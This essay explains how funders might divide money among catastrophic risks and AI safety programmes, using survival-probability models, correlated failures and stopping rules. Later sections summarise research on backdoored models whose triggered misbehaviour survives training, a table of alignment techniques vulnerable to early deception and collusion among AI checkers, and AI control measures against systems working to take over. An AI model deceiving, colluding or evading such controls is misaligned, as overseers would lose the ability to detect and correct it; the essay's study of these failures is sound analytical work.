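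An equal split gives only 13.6%. Putting everything on the 50% risk, where the budget buys the most percentage points, gives 13.3%. Putting everything on the 20% risk gives 16.0%, so a funder who simply backed the worst danger would do almost as well as one who used the formula. The 80% risk would deserve its first dollar only after the funder had eliminated the other two, which would take 5.5 times the budget. (Most people don't divide money this way: in the same authors' experiments, participants on average spread it too evenly.)

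Elga and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic to assume money always works at the same rate. With diminishing returns, the funder should still equalise the proportional gain from the next dollar across programmes, but the simple formula no longer gives the right allocation.

Suppose spending the whole budget on a risk would raise the chance of surviving it by as many points as before, but the gain grows with the square root of spending, so a quarter of the money buys half the gain. The best split is now 57.8% for the 20% risk, 39.5% for the 50% risk and 2.7% for the 80% risk, which gives a 20.4% chance of surviving everything. An equal split gives 18.7%. Spending everything on the 20% risk still gives 16.0%, which was nearly the best result before but is now clearly worse than an equal split.

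A funder who wrongly assumed constant returns, and so used the 75/25/0 split, would get 19.9%, only half a percentage point below the best result. In this case at least, the order of priority depends less on the assumption about returns than the advice to give one risk nothing does.

### Risks that look nearly hopeless

Money can do more good when spent on a risk with a very low survival probability, even if it would raise the survival probability of another risk by many more percentage points. Elga and colleagues compare two catastrophes with survival probabilities of 4% and 40%. Raising the 4% to 9% gives a 3.6% chance of surviving both, while raising the 40% to 80% gives 3.2%.

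A risk with a low survival probability can merit funding even if the money would raise that probability only slightly. Suppose one risk has a 2% survival probability and another has 80%, and spending the whole budget on the second would raise its probability by ten percentage points. The first risk should get some of the money if the whole budget would raise its survival probability by more than 0.22 points, and all of the money if the increase would be at least 0.29 points.

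Low addressability has the opposite effect from a low survival probability, and people who call a risk hopeless often mean that both numbers are low. Suppose a pessimist divides both numbers by ten for the 20% risk in the three-risk example, giving it a 2% survival probability and an addressability of two points. The ratio is still 1, so the pessimist should split the money 75/25/0, exactly as the optimist does, even though the chance of surviving everything now rises only from 0.8% to 1.6%.

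Pessimism lowers a risk's priority only if it reduces addressability by a larger proportion than survival. The priority therefore depends largely on where the remaining 2% chance of survival comes from. If it is the chance that the danger turns out to be illusory, research can't add much to it, and the money should go elsewhere. If it is the chance that somebody finds a solution in time, more research may raise it by a large proportion.

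A programme's success odds enter through addressability. If a programme has a 10% chance of adding 30 points to a risk's survival probability, it adds three points in expectation. Suppose humanity faces one risk with a 10% survival probability and another with 80%, and a funder can afford one of these invented programmes:

| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Success odds | 60% | 10% |
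| Effect of success | Raises 80% to 90% | Raises 10% to 40% |
| Expected gain on that risk | 6 points | 3 points |
| Chance of surviving both risks | 10% × 86% = 8.6% | 13% × 80% = 10.4% |

The chance was 8% to begin with, so B adds 2.4 points and A adds 0.6. B is the better choice by a factor of four, although A is six times as likely to succeed and has twice the expected effect on its own risk. (The calculation assumes that neither programme's success is correlated with surviving the other risk.)

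How much this matters depends on how large the risks are. In an online exchange about the paper, Vasco Grilo objected that the chance of surviving the near-term threats to humanity is close to 100%. If so, the reductions in separate risks nearly add up, and a funder can rank projects by percentage points of risk reduction per dollar. Elga agreed that the effect is modest when every survival probability is above 90%. Compared with raising a 99% chance of survival by one percentage point, raising a 90% chance by one point is worth 10% more, and raising an 80% chance by one point is worth about 24% more.

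The multiplier is the ratio of the two survival probabilities. Someone who gives humanity a 90% chance of surviving advanced AI and a 99% chance of surviving everything else can add up percentage points and be only slightly wrong. If they put the AI figure at 5% instead, they should count each point gained there as worth about twenty gained elsewhere. So multiplying the probabilities instead of adding points matters mostly to people who already think AI is very dangerous.

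### When the other risks are high

A very large risk also removes most of the value of reducing other risks. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a pandemic kills everyone in 2030 and, if it doesn't, a 99% chance that AI kills everyone in 2040. The chance that humanity survives both is 99% × 1% = 0.99%. Eliminating the pandemic risk raises this to 1%, a gain of 0.01 percentage points. Without the AI risk, the same work would have gained a full point. Cutting the AI risk from 99% to 98% would instead raise the chance of surviving both to 1.98%, a gain of 0.99 points, or 99 times the gain from eliminating the pandemic risk.

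However, the product only measures the chance that humanity is still there at the end. Preventing the pandemic would also give everyone ten more years of life, a large benefit that the calculation leaves out.

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) applies similar reasoning over many centuries. If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, the chance of surviving ten centuries is 11%, and the expected number of further centuries is four. Preventing one catastrophe now doesn't secure a million-year future, because another will probably cause extinction long before then.

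Thorstad tests this on an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological extinction by 1% of its current level. They assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years with a population of ten billion. Thorstad adds the other risks. If b is the biological risk per century and r is the total risk per century, a permanent 1% cut in b adds

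10¹² × 0.01b / [r(r − 0.01b)]

expected years of life, where 10¹² is the number of life-years in one century. Because r appears twice in the denominator, a tenfold increase in total risk cuts the benefit roughly a hundredfold. These are the results for the middle one of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's three estimates of biological risk:

| Assumption | Cost per year of life |
|---|---|
| Original estimate | $18–50 |
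| Total risk of 1% per century | $18–50 |
| Total risk of 20% per century | $7,100–20,000 |
| Total risk of 20%, and the work reduces biological risk only in this century | $35,000–100,000 |

The second row matches the first only by coincidence. For comparison, Thorstad uses about $100 per year of life as a benchmark for the best global health charities.

Thorstad concludes that people who argue that humanity faces high risks on many fronts may be weakening the case for reducing any of them. A funder can accept this and still give priority to the worst risk, because a low chance of surviving AI makes AI work more valuable relative to work on pandemics. If humanity is also unlikely to survive the remaining risks, both kinds of work lose value by the same factor, which doesn't affect the choice between them. But it matters a great deal to a donor choosing between AI safety and malaria nets,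 because the benefits of nets mostly arrive within a few decades.

The main way to avoid this result is to assume the Time of Perils Hypothesis, which holds that extinction risk is high now but will soon fall by orders of magnitude and stay low. Thorstad considers this a striking claim and gives reasons to doubt it. A reply, *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, argues that a modest chance that the hypothesis is true is enough. Suppose there is a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable at all, and a 10% chance that nothing else kills humanity before then. Preventing a catastrophe is then about 100 times less valuable than if it guaranteed a safe future, but that reduction hardly matters if the future could contain 10⁵² people.

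The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on small probabilities of enormous populations, so the reply will not reassure a funder who distrusts that kind of reasoning. Background risk also still reduces the value of prevention proportionally in the reply's calculation, because the second 10% is the chance of surviving everything else. The size of that reduction depends mainly on how long the dangerous period lasts.

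### Several defences against one risk

Humanity may also have several chances to stop the same catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide these into three layers:

- Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, and fails with probability c.
- Response stops it from becoming global, and fails with probability g if prevention has failed.
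- Resilience lets some people survive and recover from a global catastrophe, and fails with probability e if both earlier layers have failed.

The probability of extinction from that risk is p = c × g × e, where c, g and e are the probabilities that the three layers of defence fail. One layer that holds is enough to prevent extinction, so the advice about weak points reverses, and a cut of a given number of percentage points does the most good in the layer that already works best. If the layers fail with probabilities of 90%, 50% and 20%, p is 9%. Taking ten percentage points off the 90% layer reduces p to 8%, while taking ten off the 20% layer reduces it to 4.5%.

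Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise asking how many times money could halve each layer's probability of failure, since halving any one of these probabilities halves p. A layer that fails nearly 100% of the time is often very hard to halve. Their example is a large asteroid. People might deflect it, or store enough food to survive the aftermath. But once it hits, they can do little to stop the damage from becoming global, so money for the response layer would be wasted.

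In the same paper's AI scenario, a system kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. Because such a system could anticipate survivors' plans, shelters that work against a pandemic might not work against it. If that makes e close to 100%, most of the money should go to prevention and response.

If all three layers have a reasonable chance of working and the budget is large, diminishing returns favour spending on each of them. A small budget may run out before the return on the best layer falls to that of the next best.

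A research funder needs to know which of these structures its programmes fit. If better training methods and better monitoring could each prevent the same AI catastrophe, the programmes are redundant, and it can be right to drop one that is very unlikely to succeed. But humanity may need both to prevent people from misusing AI and to prevent AI systems from escaping human control, so dropping either one because it is less promising could be a serious mistake.

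The two kinds of model can be combined, although Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave the division of money between risks to later work. Suppose one risk has an 80% chance of causing extinction and another has a 20% chance, so that humanity has a 16% chance of surviving both. Halving the failure probability of any one layer of defence against the 80% risk raises this to 60% × 80% = 48%, while doing the same for the 20% risk raises it only to 20% × 90% = 18%. But a risk can reach 80% only if every layer against it fails at least 80% of the time, and failure probabilities that high are the hardest to halve.

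### Catastrophes that leave survivors

The product rule gives extreme priority to the most probable risk because it treats every catastrophe as destroying everything people value. If two such risks have a 90% and a 20% chance of happening, cutting the 90% risk by one percentage point is worth eight times as much as cutting the 20% risk by one point. If each catastrophe would instead destroy half of what people value, the terms in the product become 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 55% and 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%, and cutting the larger risk is worth only about 1.6 times as much.

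That calculation treats every unit of loss as equally bad, but losing another dollar usually hurts people more when they have already lost a lot. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) includes this effect in a model of disasters that each destroy part of what people consume. In that model, the background risk of other disasters can raise the value of preventing one.

In the simplest example, a catastrophe will certainly halve future consumption unless people pay to avert it. They would give up to 33% of their consumption, now and later, to avert it. If a second catastrophe of the same size is also coming, they would give up 40% to avert the first, because otherwise it would hit them when they were already poorer. They would give up 60% to avert both, rather than the 80% that the two separate amounts add up to, because paying to avert one leaves them less to spend on the other.

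Now suppose that averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Each project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, since it is worth 40% of consumption on its own. But once people have paid to avert one catastrophe, averting the other is worth only 33% of their remaining consumption, so they should avert exactly one, even though the two are identical.

These figures assume a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2, which means that an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved. Background risk raises the value of averting a catastrophe when the coefficient is above 1. When it equals 1, background risk has no effect on that value, so a government can judge each catastrophe separately.

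Martin and Pindyck sum up their general result as "benefits add, costs multiply". If Bᵢ is the benefit of averting catastrophe i and Kᵢ is the cost, both measured in utility, the best set of catastrophes to avert is the one that maximises

(1 + the sum of the Bᵢ) / (the product of the terms 1 + Kᵢ).

Suppose one catastrophe has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5, and two smaller ones each have a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.25:

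| Catastrophes averted | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| The large one | 1.33 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| The two small ones | 1.41 |

If people can avert only one catastrophe, the large one is the best choice, but the best set of catastrophes to avert doesn't include it. A government that worked down a ranked list would therefore start with the wrong project. Checking every combination is the only method that always finds the best set.

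Martin and Pindyck also use rough numbers for seven real threats: a deadly virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. Averting each one on its own is worth more than it costs. But with a risk aversion of 2, society should leave climate change and earthquakes alone. With a risk aversion of 4, it should tackle climate change but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. Martin and Pindyck call the estimates speculative, and the reversal on climate change shows how much the answer depends on risk aversion, which no one can measure precisely.

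Foundations can mostly ignore this problem. The projects in that list would permanently cost between 1% and 4% of all consumption, whereas the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI and biosecurity in 2026 is about a thousandth of 1% of the world's annual output. When a fixed budget is that small, the cost term in the formula barely depends on how the funder divides the money, and the benefits of different programmes can be added together. Halving the frequency of a catastrophe also brings half the benefit of eliminating it, measured in utility. So for partial catastrophes, a foundation can go back to comparing the benefit of the next dollar in each programme.

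Martin and Pindyck's model doesn't work for extinction. When risk aversion is above 1, its measure of welfare makes the loss of all consumption infinitely bad, so even a tiny chance of extinction would outweigh everything else in the model. The model also values preventing one disaster more when others are possible, because the others could leave survivors poorer, but extinction leaves no survivors. A funder worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks that would cost a few per cent of output can add up benefits, whereas one worried about losing control of a superintelligent system has to multiply survival probabilities. Neither method suits a disaster that killed billions but left people who might rebuild, and where it ranks depends on how likely the funder thinks recovery would be.

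## Models in which risks or programmes are linked

The ranking by s/a that Elga and colleagues derived holds only for independent risks, and the main AI risks probably aren't independent. A government that can't stop criminals from misusing AI often won't be able to make companies keep control of their own systems, so both catastrophes would tend to happen in the same futures. Research programmes can be linked too, since several may depend on the same assumption, which turns out to be false.

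### Risks that occur together

Suppose there are two risks of extinction, one of 10% and one of 90%. Eliminating a risk only helps in futures where it would have been the only catastrophe, because in the others humanity dies out anyway. The gain is therefore the probability that the risk occurs alone, which depends on how the two are linked:

| Link between the risks | Total risk | Saved by eliminating the 10% risk | Saved by eliminating the 90% risk |
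|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 91% | 1 point | 81 points |
| The smaller occurs only where the larger does | 90% | 0 points | 80 points |
| They never occur together | 100% | 10 points | 90 points |

Eliminating the larger risk is better in all three cases. It is worth nine times as much as eliminating the smaller one if the two risks are mutually exclusive, and 81 times as much if they are independent. If the smaller risk occurs only when the larger one does, eliminating the smaller one alone has no value.

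In the 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord recommends testing a ranking of risks under three assumptions about how the risks are linked. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a list of queries about the book, outlines the procedure. The funder ranks the risks as if they were independent, then fully correlated, then fully anti-correlated, and compares the results. If the same risk comes first each time, the funder doesn't need to know which assumption is right.

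The ranking above passes this test easily, but no funder can buy the elimination of a 90% risk. Suppose instead that one grant could either eliminate the 10% risk or cut the 90% risk to 85%:

| Use of the grant | Independent | Smaller only where larger | Never together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminate the 10% risk | 1 point | 0 points | 10 points |
| Cut the 90% risk to 85% | 4.5 points | 4.4 points | 5 points |

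The figure of 4.4 assumes that the cut is equally likely to work whether or not the smaller catastrophe would also happen. Cutting the larger risk is better in the first two cases, but eliminating the smaller one is twice as good in the third, so this ranking fails the test.

The third case is probably rare. An example would be one danger that exists only if highly capable AI arrives before 2035 and another that exists only if it arrives later. The earlier example of a pandemic in 2030 and an AI catastrophe in 2040 is different. Those can't both kill everyone either, but preventing the pandemic leaves people exposed to the AI catastrophe, so the gain is the same as for independent risks.

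Ord expects some positive correlation between most pairs of risks, which would put reality somewhere between the first two cases. One likely reason is that risks share causes. Ord puts total existential risk over the next hundred years (the risk of extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential) at about one in six. Ord guesses that about a tenth of that risk, or 1.7 percentage points, would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight each other. This is more than Ord attributes to most of the individual risks in the book. A funder may therefore do better by funding work on a shared cause than by choosing between the risks that cause contributes to.

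Adding up percentage points works well enough for small independent risks, but correlation can make the sum misleading. If a 1% risk occurs only where a 5% risk does, the total risk is 5%, and eliminating only the smaller one does not reduce it.

The link between risks also matters for Ord's rule for dividing the world's spending. When risks are equally tractable, or nobody knows which is more tractable, Ord would fund each in proportion to its contribution to total risk. If "contribution" means how many percentage points total risk would fall if that risk were eliminated, the 10% risk in the first example should get 1.2% of the money, none of it, or 10%, depending on the link. One question in *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* is whether anyone can estimate such correlations reliably. Humanity has no record of past extinctions to estimate them from, so testing the extremes may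 be the best a funder can do.

### Several programmes with the same aim

Suppose that three research programmes have the same aim and that one success would be enough. Programme A has a 40% chance of success. B has a 35% chance, but it rests on the same theory as A and can succeed only if A does. C has a 10% chance, independent of A and B. All three cost the same, and the funder can afford two.

| Programmes funded | Chance that at least one succeeds |
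|---|---|
| A and B | 40% |
| B and C | 41.5% |
| A and C | 46% |

A funder who backed the two likeliest programmes would end up with the worst pair, because B's 35% chance of success falls entirely in cases where A has already solved the problem. The value of a second programme depends on its chance of working if the first one fails, which is 10% for C and zero for B.

However, C is the better second choice only if A and B are very strongly linked, with more than about 83% of B's successes coinciding with A's. C adds six percentage points to A's 40%, and B adds more than that if over six of its 35 points fall in cases where A fails. If A and B were independent, B would add 21 points. A funder therefore shouldn't drop B merely because it resembles A.

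A more realistic link is a shared assumption that may be false. Suppose several programmes all rely on people finding it much easier to check an AI's work than to do that work themselves, and there is a 50% chance that this is true where it matters. If it is true, each programme has an 80% chance of success, independently of the others. If it is false, they all fail. Overall, each programme has a 40% chance of success. Funding two gives a 48% chance of at least one success, funding three gives 49.6%, and funding more can never raise the chance above 50%.

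In this case, C is still a slightly worse second choice than another programme of the same kind as the first, adding six points rather than eight. But C is clearly the better third choice, adding 5.2 points compared with 1.6 for another programme of the same kind. An unrelated long shot therefore becomes relatively more attractive as a funder spends more on one family of ideas.

A funder who chooses programmes one at a time can miss the best combination, even by picking the one that adds most at each step. Suppose ten scenarios are equally likely and the budget pays for two programmes. Programme A works in scenarios 1 to 4, D works in 1, 2 and 5, and E works in 3, 4 and 6. A is the best single programme, so the funder picks it first, and adding D or E brings the total to five scenarios. Funding D and E instead would cover six. If all programmes cost the same and one success is enough, always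 adding the programme that most improves the odds still gives at least 63% of the best achievable odds.

### Which safety techniques fail together

A technique produced by a successful programme can still fail in use. Companies therefore plan to rely on defence in depth, the use of several safeguards so that safety holds even if some fail. This works badly if the safeguards tend to fail in the same circumstances (correlated failures).

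Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate how much depends on this. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent. If they always failed in the same circumstances, all ten would fail 10% of the time, and a single safeguard with a 1% failure rate would be ten times safer. (Cotton-Barratt and colleagues avoid this problem in their three-layer model by defining each layer's failure probability as the chance that it fails once the earlier layers have failed.)

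Safety methods have already failed together in some experiments. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues on a model with a "backdoor", which made it misbehave only when its prompt contained a certain trigger. Three standard training methods together did not remove the behaviour.

To see how widespread the problem might be, Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven failure modes. They define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety:

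- **Cost:** developers are unwilling or unable to pay the "safety tax", which is mainly a loss of performance.
- **Capability jumps:** AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden leaps.
- **Early deception:** from early in training, models have a strong tendency to pretend to share human goals.
- **Collusion:** AI systems that are supposed to check each other cooperate against people.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
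- **Hard evaluation:** judging a piece of work is not much easier than producing it.
- **Bad generalisation:** models learn to behave well in training but act dangerously in new situations.

These are the scores in their table:

| Technique | How it works | Vulnerable to |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate a model's outputs, and training rewards what they prefer | Everything except cost and collusion |
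| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | An AI rates the outputs using principles that people wrote | Everything except cost |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | Everything except cost |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides and a person picks the winner | Everything except early deception; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change the internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty | Early deception, bad generalisation |
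| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own | Cost; capability jumps and collusion unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, and a stronger AI learns from the combined work | Cost, bad generalisation |

Dung and Mai reached each score by argument. They reasoned, for instance, that human feedback is safe from collusion because no second AI takes part. They marked debate as vulnerable to capability jumps because a person judging two superintelligent debaters might be like a gorilla judging two humans. They had less evidence on whether AI feedback is vulnerable to emergent misalignment, because the original study of emergent misalignment mainly used OpenAI models, and nobody outside the company knew whether those models had been trained with AI feedback. They marked the technique as vulnerable because it resembles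 human feedback.

The three techniques that are cheapest to add to current training methods have almost the same failure modes. AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same six, and human feedback has five of those. Debate and representation engineering have only one marked failure mode in common, bad generalisation.

Dung and Mai's table doesn't always match their text. The table marks iterated amplification as safe from early deception and collusion, but they conclude in the text that it may be prone to both, because AIs working on separate parts of a task could still reach superhuman ability. They later name only debate and Scientist AI as exceptions to the danger of early deception, which also contradicts the table. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four failure modes instead of two, and is no longer tied with Scientist AI for the fewest.

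Dung and Mai are also inconsistent about the pairing of debate with representation engineering. In both the table and the detailed discussion, they list bad generalisation as a weakness of representation engineering, partly because the method might train a model to deceive more effectively. But when they recommend the pair, they write as if representation engineering were vulnerable only to early deception. If it is also vulnerable to bad generalisation, that failure could defeat both techniques at once. They also mark capability jumps as "unclear" for Scientist AI in the table but call them a failure mode in the text.

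Dung and Mai's main advice for funders is that research should often favour a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as everything else. They single out Scientist AI and iterated amplification as promising in theory. They suggest large public projects for this work because competing private companies probably won't accept the loss of performance. They consider Scientist AI more tractable because iterated amplification needs people to break down tasks, which is expensive and may limit how capable the system can become.

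They also want much more research on fitting debate into standard training, with representation engineering as an additional layer if the two prove compatible. They call bad generalisation one of the field's most pressing research areas because they consider every technique except Scientist AI vulnerable to it.

The scores are judgements, not measurements, and Dung and Mai describe the whole analysis as exploratory. Counting shared failure modes leaves out how likely each one is. Two techniques that share a single weakness with a 50% chance of arising may be a worse combination than two that share five very unlikely ones. A shared weakness also does not mean that both techniques will fail. If each has a 30% chance of missing a deceptive model, and their misses are independent, both will miss it only 9% of the time.

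Scientist AI and iterated amplification may also look good partly because nobody has tried them at scale. Researchers discovered emergent misalignment by experimenting on existing models, and they can't run the same experiments on systems that don't exist yet. New techniques will tend to have few known failures for this reason alone.

Cost also differs from the other failure modes. Representation engineering might still provide safety if two debaters colluded, but it can't make debate cheaper, and a company that uses both has to pay for both.

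The basic argument for unusual techniques still stands. Suppose existing safeguards will hold unless a model is deceptive, and there is a 20% chance that it is. A programme with 70% odds of producing another safeguard that deceptive models can evade would leave the risk at 20%. A programme with 10% odds of producing one that stops half of the deceptive models would cut it to 19%. But the funder needs to know how the new safeguard would perform where the existing ones fail, and a table of ticks and crosses gives only a rough guess at that.

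### Programmes that need each other

Some programmes achieve little unless another one also succeeds. If Scientist AI reduces performance as much as Dung and Mai expect, making it work will help only if somebody also persuades governments or companies to accept that loss. This is why Dung and Mai regard political action as central.

Suppose the research has a 50% chance of success and the political campaign has an independent 20% chance. The chance that both succeed is 10%. Raising the research's chance to 60% would increase this to 12%, while raising the campaign's to 30% would increase it to 15%. If the same money buys ten percentage points in either programme, it should go to the one less likely to succeed, just as it should go to the worse of two risks when humanity must survive both.

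Correlation makes complementary programmes more useful, although it makes redundant ones less so. If the campaign succeeds only in futures where the research does (perhaps because politicians want to see a working system first), the chance that both succeed is 20%, compared with 10% if the programmes were independent.

A funder that reviews its programmes one at a time can easily get these cases wrong. It might end the campaign because a 20% chance of success looks poor, without noticing that this also makes the research worthless unless another funder takes over the campaign. Similarly, if one foundation considers only the research and another only the campaign before work begins, each may correctly conclude that its half would achieve nothing alone, and both will decline. Funders should therefore decide on complementary programmes jointly, weighing the 10% chance that both succeed against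 their combined cost and whatever else that money could buy.

Techniques that are hard to combine pose a milder version of the same problem. Debate assumes that a model acquires its abilities and its alignment in a single process, while representation engineering changes a model that already has its abilities. Each might be useful alone, but they are worth much more together if somebody works out how to combine them. A small project to do that could be a better use of money than improving either technique further, although the project would not make AI safer by itself.

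### When other people respond

A grant can also change how much safety work others do. When one donor pays for a project, other donors and AI companies may spend their money elsewhere.

Safety work helps an AI company's business by protecting its reputation and helping it avoid lawsuits and regulation. Suppose a company spends money on safety until another dollar would help its business just as much if spent on making its models more capable. If a foundation then pays for safety work the company would otherwise have done, such as training models not to take harmful actions, the company can spend the savings on capabilities. In that case, the grant produces almost no extra safety.

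A broader version of the argument concerns warning signs, meaning visible incidents that fall short of catastrophe. If an AI system hacks into another company's computers, for example, the public, governments and AI companies become more worried and put more effort into safety. As incidents then become less frequent, people worry less and the effort falls again. Safety effort therefore settles at the level that seems adequate given the incidents people see. A funder who prevents incidents also prevents the worry, and so may displace regulation or company spending that would have followed. The net effect could be close to zero, or even harmful if a sufficiently alarming incident would have led to an international treaty.

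This argument favours some programmes with poor odds. Research on verifying compliance with a treaty and theoretical work that would help only with much more capable systems both do little to prevent incidents now, so they don't displace much. Suppose a reliable programme is worth 10 units before anyone responds to it, and a long shot that displaces nothing is worth 3. The long shot is better if other people's responses cancel more than 70% of the reliable programme's benefit.

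The timing of safeguards also matters. AI control research develops ways to monitor and restrict AI systems that may be working against their operators. While AI systems are too weak to take over even without these measures, using them mainly prevents incidents that people could learn from. The measures become essential once systems could take over without them. Taken literally, this would mean developing control methods now but not using them until they are needed.

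That conclusion requires knowing when AI systems become capable of a takeover, which nobody is likely to know precisely. Companies also need practice with control methods before they can depend on them. Switching the methods on a year too late could be disastrous, while a year too early would lose only some warning signs.

Governments may also respond to an incident too slowly. They can take years to act, and they can act too weakly or in the wrong way. If dangerous systems arrive before the regulation that an incident would have prompted, preventing the incident does not displace any useful regulation.

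Even if a company responds promptly to a safety problem, its work may be a poor substitute for that of researchers who care about the underlying problem. A company that wants to avoid embarrassment can train its models to look safe, which reduces visible incidents but not the danger from models that hide their intentions. The researchers' work may therefore be worth much more than the work it displaces.

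Allowing incidents to influence public opinion also means letting people suffer preventable harm, and many funders would refuse for that reason alone. The political benefit is uncertain too, since small early incidents might lead to just enough safety work to prevent the large one that would have produced a treaty.

Safety research can also increase later safety work instead of displacing it. Research that makes a safeguard cheaper may persuade companies to use more of it, and research that detects dangerous behaviour can create warning signs instead of removing them. In one calculation, Cotton-Barratt assumed that safety work done today attracts more work later. The possibility of displacement is still a good reason to ask what a company would have done without the grant, especially if the proposed work has obvious commercial value. But nobody has measured how much later effort is displaced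 by preventing incidents, so displacement is a weak reason to avoid preventing them.

### When a ranking by odds still works

In the simplest cases, a funder can rank programmes by their odds of success and fund them from the top down. This works only if the programmes cost the same and have equally valuable aims, and if the odds measure how much the money raises a programme's chance of success, not its total chance.

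If the programmes have separate aims whose values can be added together, correlation between them does not change their ranking. Two programmes with odds of 40% and 35% produce 0.75 successes on average, whether they tend to succeed together or separately. But correlation makes it more likely that both fail, which matters to a funder who would accept a lower average to avoid getting nothing.

If one success is enough and the programmes are independent, the funder should choose those with the highest odds of success, because this minimises the chance that they all fail. (The standard results in search theory about when to stop also assume independence.) If the programmes are linked, the one with the highest odds is still the best single choice, but the funder should choose the second by its odds of working if the first fails. The funder can't learn those odds by asking an adviser only how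 likely each programme is to work.

If programmes depend on each other, ranking them separately doesn't work, although a funder can still rank whole packages by the odds that everything in them succeeds. If other people respond to the grants, the ranking holds only if their responses cancel about the same share of each programme's benefit. This is most plausible for programmes of the same type, such as two interpretability projects that AI companies would be equally likely to fund themselves. It is least plausible when one programme improves a product that companies already sell and the other develops a theory that none of them would pay for.

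## Rules for stopping a programme with poor odds

Funders usually revisit how they divide their money. After a programme has run for a few years, the funder knows more about it and has to decide whether to pay for another year.

### Odds that money cannot move

The case for stopping is strongest when a programme is unrecoverable, meaning that no sum the funder could afford would noticeably raise its odds of success. Suppose a programme has a 2% chance of reaching its aim, but only because a mathematician in an unrelated field might prove the theorem it needs. The chance would stay at 2% whether the funder doubled the budget or closed the programme. The next grant therefore adds nothing, however important the aim, because its expected benefit is the increase in the odds, here zero, multiplied by the value of success.

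Continuing a programme with poor odds may waste researchers' time, which can be a bigger loss than the money. A good researcher who spends five years on a hopeless proof could have spent them on something that might work. Students also take a large grant as a sign that a topic is promising, so each new cohort loses time to it too. And if outsiders believe that a funded team is dealing with a problem, they are less likely to try another approach.

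Past spending is no reason to continue a programme. If a funder has already put $40 million into one, that money is gone whether or not the funder adds another $5 million, so the decision should depend only on what the $5 million would achieve. Funders can find this hard to accept, partly because stopping makes the earlier grants look like a mistake.

If the odds can't change, there is no good reply to this argument. The funder might value the programme's by-products, such as the training its students receive, but could probably buy those more cheaply elsewhere.

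Low odds alone don't justify stopping a programme. If a programme's 2% chance of success would fall to 0.5% without the next grant, the grant adds 1.5 percentage points, which may be more than it would add to a programme with much better odds.

The rest of the argument for stopping is also weaker for a programme like this. Keeping its staff on the programme is a loss to the field only if they would otherwise do useful safety work. Past spending is no reason to continue, but what it paid for may be one. If finishing the programme would cost $5 million and give a 5% chance of success, while a new programme with the same aim would cost $45 million and give a 10% chance, the old one offers 4.5 times the chance of success per dollar.

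In practice, nobody can be sure that a programme is unrecoverable. A funder who is 90% sure, and who thinks a grant would add five percentage points to the chance of success if the programme were recoverable, should count the grant as adding half a point. That may be too little to justify the money. The funder should revise this estimate as results come in or fail to appear.

### Learning from empty years

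Suppose a programme has a 20% chance of being tractable. A tractable programme reaches a milestone in half of all years, and an intractable one never does. A year without a milestone is what a funder would expect from an intractable programme, but it also happens half the time in a tractable one. So the chance that the programme is tractable after one empty year is

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) = 11.1%.

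Each further empty year halves the first term again. In the table below, a milestone is worth 40 units.

| Empty years so far | Chance that the programme is tractable | Chance of a milestone next year | Expected value of next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 4.0 |
| 1 | 11.1% | 5.6% | 2.2 |
| 2 | 5.9% | 2.9% | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3.0% | 1.5% | 0.6 |

When to stop depends on what else the money could do. If a year's grant would produce 1 unit of good in its best alternative use, the funder should pay for up to three years and then give up. If the alternative would produce 2 units, the limit is two years, and if it would produce 5, the programme should never start. But if the alternative would produce only half a unit, even a programme with a 3% chance of being tractable deserves a fourth year. (Looking one year ahead is enough here because the odds only get worse while nothing happens. If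 the next year isn't worth its cost, no later one will be.)

A decade without results is much weaker evidence against slow research, such as a mathematical theory, than against a project meant to produce a working tool within a year. If a tractable programme would reach a milestone in only one year out of ten, three empty years reduce the chance that it is tractable from 20% to 15%, and ten reduce it to 8%. But the slow programme was a worse investment from the start, because its first year has only a 2% chance of producing a milestone and is worth 0.8 units instead of 4.

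The milestone also has to be one that an intractable programme would rarely achieve. Suppose the milestone is a published paper, and an intractable programme publishes one in a quarter of years. A year without a paper then reduces the 20% only to 14%, and a year with a paper raises it only to 33%.

People can agree on all of this and read the evidence correctly, yet disagree about when to stop because they started with different estimates, such as 20% and 60%, of the chance that the programme is tractable. Someone who starts at 60% will put the chance at 16% after three years without results, and should fund the programme for up to five years when the alternative is worth 1 unit.

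### Trying the long shot first

The best alternative is often another programme with the same aim, which might also fail. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, worked out which option to try first and when to stop. In this model, each option is a closed box with a known opening cost and an unknown reward. The searcher opens boxes one at a time, then keeps only the best reward found. In research, the boxes might be rival technologies of which people will use only one.

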